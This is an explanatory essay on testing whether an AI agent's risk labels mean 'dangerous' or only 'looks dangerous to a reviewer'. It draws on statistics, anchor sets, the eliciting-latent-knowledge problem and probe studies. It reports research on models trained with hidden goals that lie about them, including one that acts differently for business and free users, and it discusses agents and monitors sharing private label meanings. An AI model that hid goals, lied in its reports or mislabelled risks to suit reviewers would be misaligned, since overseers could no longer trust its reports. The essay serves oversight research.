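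Blind relabelling works differently for category tags, because a tag may have no stated definition for reviewers to apply. Reviewers can instead look at outputs that share a tag and try to name what the outputs have in common. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted sentences from a reasoning model's chains of thought into 15 groups according to the model's internal activity. The language model o4-mini read examples from each group and wrote a name and a description. Then a person did the same without seeing o4-mini's names.

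The person's and o4-mini's names matched exactly for 8 groups, matched partly for 6 and disagreed for 1. Where they differed, the person tended to describe the subject, while o4-mini tended to describe the kind of reasoning. For one group, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". For the group where they disagreed, the person wrote "Logical & Combinatorial Statements" and o4-mini wrote "Stating Intermediate Results".

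Venhoff and colleagues count 14 of 15 as agreement and call this strong validation. That standard seems too lenient for anyone who intends to rely on the tags. A sentence that works out compound interest applies a known formula but doesn't calculate a physical property, so it would fit only one of the two names in the partial match. With only 15 groups, the underlying rate of exact matches could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. The names also came from o4-mini, not the model whose sentences they described, so the comparison doesn't show what that model would have called its own categories.

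Matching names wouldn't show that two people mean the same thing, because they can use the same name but disagree about which examples it covers. A stricter test would be to give each name to someone new, ask them to sort fresh examples by it, and compare the results. This resembles the plug-in evaluation that Hewitt and colleagues used for invented words. Venhoff and colleagues had a language model do this kind of sorting to help choose their groups. When they checked their automatic graders against people, agreement was only about 0.45 to 0.52 overall, but kappa reached 0.80 for the well-defined categories.

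### How many labels to review

Reviewers in the example could relabel some of the actions marked HIGH each month and see what share are really dangerous. Before the update it is 24.6%, and afterwards 15.4%. The number they need to review depends on how much error the company will accept. A common standard is 80% *power*, which means detecting a real change of this size four times out of five, and 5% *significance*, which means raising a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. For two shares p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of cases per period is

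n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 290 reviewed flags before the update and 290 after it. The agents have to take about 4,500 actions to produce that many. A team that reviewed 30 flags a month would probably not notice the change for a long time.

The more serious effect of the update is that missed dangers rise from 40 to 100. To detect this rise directly, reviewers would have to sample the actions not marked HIGH, where the dangerous share rises from 0.43% to 1.07%. The same formula gives a sample size of about 2,800 actions per period, nearly ten times as many. Even a sample that large would contain only about 12 dangerous actions before the update and 30 after. Companies may therefore be tempted to review only the flags, which are quicker to check but exclude every missed danger.

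Overseers also can't tell by reviewing flags whether the agent's labelling has changed or dangerous actions have become more or less common. If dangerous actions fell from 2% to 1.1% of the total, only about 15% of HIGH labels would be true, the same share as in the example, even without an update.

### The same cases after every update

Testers can avoid this confusion by using an *anchor set*, which is a fixed collection of cases with agreed labels. They run the system on these cases after each update. Since the cases stay the same, any change in the results has to come from the system or from chance.

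Testers can also include as many dangerous cases as they like. If they use separate sets for the old and new versions, they need about 36 cases in each, by the formula, to detect a fall from 80% to 50%. Using the same cases for both versions requires fewer, because testers can ignore every case that got the same label twice. If six cases changed and all six lost their HIGH label, the chance of all six changing in the same direction without any real shift would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. This is *McNemar's test*, which Cong and colleagues also used to compare two ways of auditing the same records. If 30% of the dangerous cases lost HIGH and none gained it, 25 dangerous cases would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

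The small rise among safe actions, from 5% to about 5.6%, is much harder to confirm and would take roughly 21,000 safe anchors in each of two separate sets. This matters less here because the missed dangers account for most of the damage, but it means a small anchor set can't show that nothing has changed.

An anchor set also provides little evidence about kinds of action it doesn't contain. It needs plenty of borderline cases, because a set of only obvious ones will miss a change that affects the borderline. A new tool may introduce commands unlike any of the anchors. If the developers accidentally train on the set, the model could label those cases correctly and others badly. A case that arose after two hundred steps of real work may also get a different label when testers present it on its own. Testers can reduce this problem by replaying the whole record, several times if the model's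 labels vary from run to run.

People have to relabel the anchors from time to time as well, in case their own standard has changed.

### Giving the labels to a different reader

An agent and its monitor can develop a private understanding of the labels that none of these comparisons would identify. Suppose the company's usual monitor stops 190 of the 200 dangerous actions, although the agent marked only 160 of them HIGH. The monitor has learned from experience that this agent's LOW is unreliable for database commands. A new monitor that follows the stated definition stops only 160. The difference shows the old monitor relies on something that isn't in the documentation.

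This is the same idea as swapping partners in Jacob and colleagues' strategy game. A label fails the test if its usual reader does much better with it than a competent stranger does. The private code isn't necessarily harmful, and here it helps the monitor catch 30 more dangers. But the company would lose that protection if it replaced the monitor, and an engineer reading the same labels wouldn't catch those extra dangers.

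The new monitor may also do worse because it is a weaker reader. Testers can check this by giving both monitors a set of commands that engineers have labelled according to the definition. If the new monitor does worse on those too, the agent's labels are not the problem. Testers also learn nothing from the swap if the new monitor shares the old one's habits, which is likely when both are language models, so at least one of them should be a person.

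### Changing one fact at a time

None of these tests shows which features of an action affect its label. Suppose the 60 dangerous actions that lost their HIGH label after the update all delete files inside the project folder. The updated model may have started to treat everything in that folder as safe. To find out, the engineer can take one record, make copies that differ in a single fact, and ask the model to label each copy.

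The table uses the deletion of `old_exports` and shows which label each of three possible rules would produce.

| Version of the record | "Dangerous" | "Outside the project folder" | "Has an alarming name" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the folder, no backup | HIGH | LOW | LOW |
| Inside the folder, with a backup | LOW | LOW | LOW |
| Outside the folder, with a backup | LOW | HIGH | LOW |
| Inside the folder, with a backup, renamed `critical_data` | LOW | LOW | HIGH |

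All three rules give LOW for the second version, so a correct label there wouldn't help the engineer work out which rule the system is using. The engineer can tell the rules apart with the other three versions.

Cong and colleagues built 100 pairs of records on this principle. Both records in a pair end with the same action, such as sending a marketing draft to an outside platform. In one record the action is allowed, and in the other an earlier step makes it a violation, for example because the draft now contains confidential prices. A checker that saw only the final action detected 9% of the violations. One that worked out the state of the whole workflow detected 96%, and it approved 94% of the allowed actions. If the test had included only violations, a checker could have scored 100% by objecting to everything. Several existing safety programs missed every violation, and the best of them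 missed 39%.

An edit can have side effects, so it needs a control. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, compared pairs of records that were identical except for the description of the tool the agent used. In one record of each pair, missing information in that description made the action unsafe. Three safety models gave the unsafe record a higher danger score no more often than chance. As a control, the researchers made the same kind of edit to the description of a tool the agent never used. That edit should make no difference, and if it had, the models would have been responding to the editing itself.

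When a label stays the same after a relevant fact changes, the model may have overlooked the change. The engineer can ask the model whether a backup exists. If it answers correctly and still marks the deletion LOW, it didn't overlook the fact, and either its rule for the label is wrong or the label is dishonest. A more basic problem is that testers can change only the features they think of, so moving folders, for example, wouldn't reveal that the label depended on the time of day.

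### Why no record of use settles the meaning

Philosophers have long known that any finite number of examples fits more than one rule. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit or an attached part of a rabbit, and pointing can't settle which, because the two always appear together. Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, described someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past answers fit both addition and a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

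Most alternatives like these are too strange to worry an engineer, but a model could plausibly use HIGH for actions that would look dangerous to a reviewer instead of actions that are dangerous. The two rules give the same label whenever reviewers judge the danger correctly. They give different labels when a dangerous action looks safe, which is when an overseer most needs the label.

The example assumed that somebody knows which 200 actions are dangerous. A real company has only its reviewers' judgements. Suppose that 20 of the 200 look harmless to every reviewer. An agent that marked those 20 LOW would be scored as correct, and one that correctly marked them HIGH would be scored as raising 20 false alarms. Blind relabelling and anchor sets would both favour the agent that predicts the reviewers' judgements.

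In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this problem precise by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose video looks best. A burglar might replace the diamond with a fake, or the system itself might tamper with the camera. To predict the video, the system would have to account for the tampering, but nobody watching the video could see it. So the developers train a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

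People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both match the training answers perfectly if those answers were all correct. The *direct translator* works out what the system has inferred about the room and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. If people make any mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator matches the answers better because it reproduces the mistakes.

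Five years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model is trained on an engineer's labels of whether code is correct. It could learn to report either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would think so. If the engineer is always right during training but would be wrong about some code outside it, training that depends only on behaviour may produce a model that predicts the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, an ideally capable model is certain to predict the engineer instead of answering honestly.

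The first result shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It assumes that training does not favour any model over others that perform equally well, but real training may favour some, such as simpler ones. Nobody knows which reporter this would make more likely. The second result assumes a model that performs perfectly in every situation, which no real system does.

Rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is happening inside the system does not rule out the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a human simulator could still earn that reward by using the system's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of different quality, in the hope that it can then answer as it would for an ideal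 one. But even the best evaluator in training is fallible, so this also relies on the model extending the pattern in the intended way.

Testers can partly check what a label means by hiding a danger from the reviewers. They could plant a script that deletes a database only on the last day of the month, confirm its effect in a sandbox, and check that experienced reviewers pass it as safe. A model that marks the script HIGH isn't just predicting those reviewers' judgment. It could still be predicting the judgment of someone who knows as much as the testers, so the test leaves open what the label means for dangers that the testers couldn't have discovered either.

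### Evidence from inside the model

The proof by Friedl and colleagues covers training that depends only on what a model does. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it works, often with a *probe*, a small program trained to detect something specific in those numbers. If a model represents a command as dangerous but outputs LOW, a probe might reveal the conflict.

A model's internal activity sometimes contains a distinction that its label lacks. Jiao and Anderson's safety models failed to separate the records with different tool descriptions, but a simple reading of their internal activity ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weaker near the end, where the model produces its verdict. Openly harmful content and unsafe use of a tool appeared as nearly unrelated patterns, and a reading tuned to one was worse at detecting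 the other. A model may therefore have no single internal quantity that corresponds to "dangerous", so a HIGH label could reflect one kind of danger but not the other.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can tell a lie from an honest statement when the text gives no clue. They used eight versions of a model, each of which had learned a hidden goal and learned to deny it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so some of its denials were lies and others were true. For five of the eight, a probe scored a false denial higher than a true one 90.4% to 99.7% of the time. For the other three, the rates were 83%, 81% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

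This is direct evidence that the same words can correspond to different internal states. The researchers also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and looked at the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". These probabilities worked about as well as the probe, with a median of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. An engineer might therefore get much of the benefit of a probe by asking a follow-up question about a risk label and reading the same probabilities.

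One version of the model had the goal of steering business customers towards a fictional cloud company, but behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal to business customers, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, when serving free users, the model in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. A label that passes an internal check in a test environment may need another check where the agent works.

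Earlier results were less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide something and tested several detectors on them. They scored each detector by averaging its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5. Two kinds of probe and a method based on answer probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

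Seven of Hollinsworth's eight models came from this earlier work, so better probes and more training data have probably helped. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, though, because a probe can rank lies above honest answers very well even if nobody knows where to set the cut-off. Both groups also face a circular problem that Cooney and colleagues point out. To evaluate a lie detector, researchers need known lies, which they can identify only if they already have some way of detecting lies. Both groups relied on the models' chains of thought, so their results don't cover lies that leave no trace there.

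Like a model, a probe can learn the wrong rule. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on requests like those in their training data, but some recognised almost none of the harmful requests from other collections. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these harmless requests as harmful. They also flagged 40–80% of innocent questions with violent-sounding words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes had found something inside the models that was closer to whether a request looks dangerous than to whether it is.

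Probes for agents' actions have similar limits. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained one to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. The correct answers came from groups of keywords, so a perfect probe would have reproduced any mistakes in those groups. Jiao and Anderson's best detector, trained on six collections of agent records, scored an average of 86.2 out of 100. Its score fell to 65.7 on collections left out of its training.

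Internal evidence could still help distinguish "dangerous" from "would look dangerous to a reviewer". A developer could train one probe on what commands actually did in a sandbox and another on reviewers' opinions of the same commands. The useful cases are those where the two probes disagree, such as the script that deletes a database at the end of the month. If the model's HIGH labels matched the second probe in those cases, the engineer would have reason to think that HIGH meant "would look dangerous to a reviewer".

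A correlation wouldn't prove that the model uses either pattern to choose its label. Researchers can test that by strengthening or removing the pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* used this method to test whether an internal measure of harmfulness affects models' refusals. Tatsat and Shater also altered internal features, but they measured only the effect on their probe, and they note that this doesn't show what controls the agent's action. If removing the pattern for actual danger changed the label from HIGH to LOW, and removing the pattern for reviewers' opinions did not, the intended meaning would become much more plausible.

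None of the studies described here has run this experiment on a risk label. The experiment would also need commands whose danger the developer could verify, so the probe for actual danger might learn to recognise only dangers that a sandbox can reveal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for truth generalise reasonably well from limited training, but identifies the main challenge as finding patterns that stay reliable on questions people can't check. For a risk label, those questions concern commands whose harm neither the reviewers nor the sandbox would catch.
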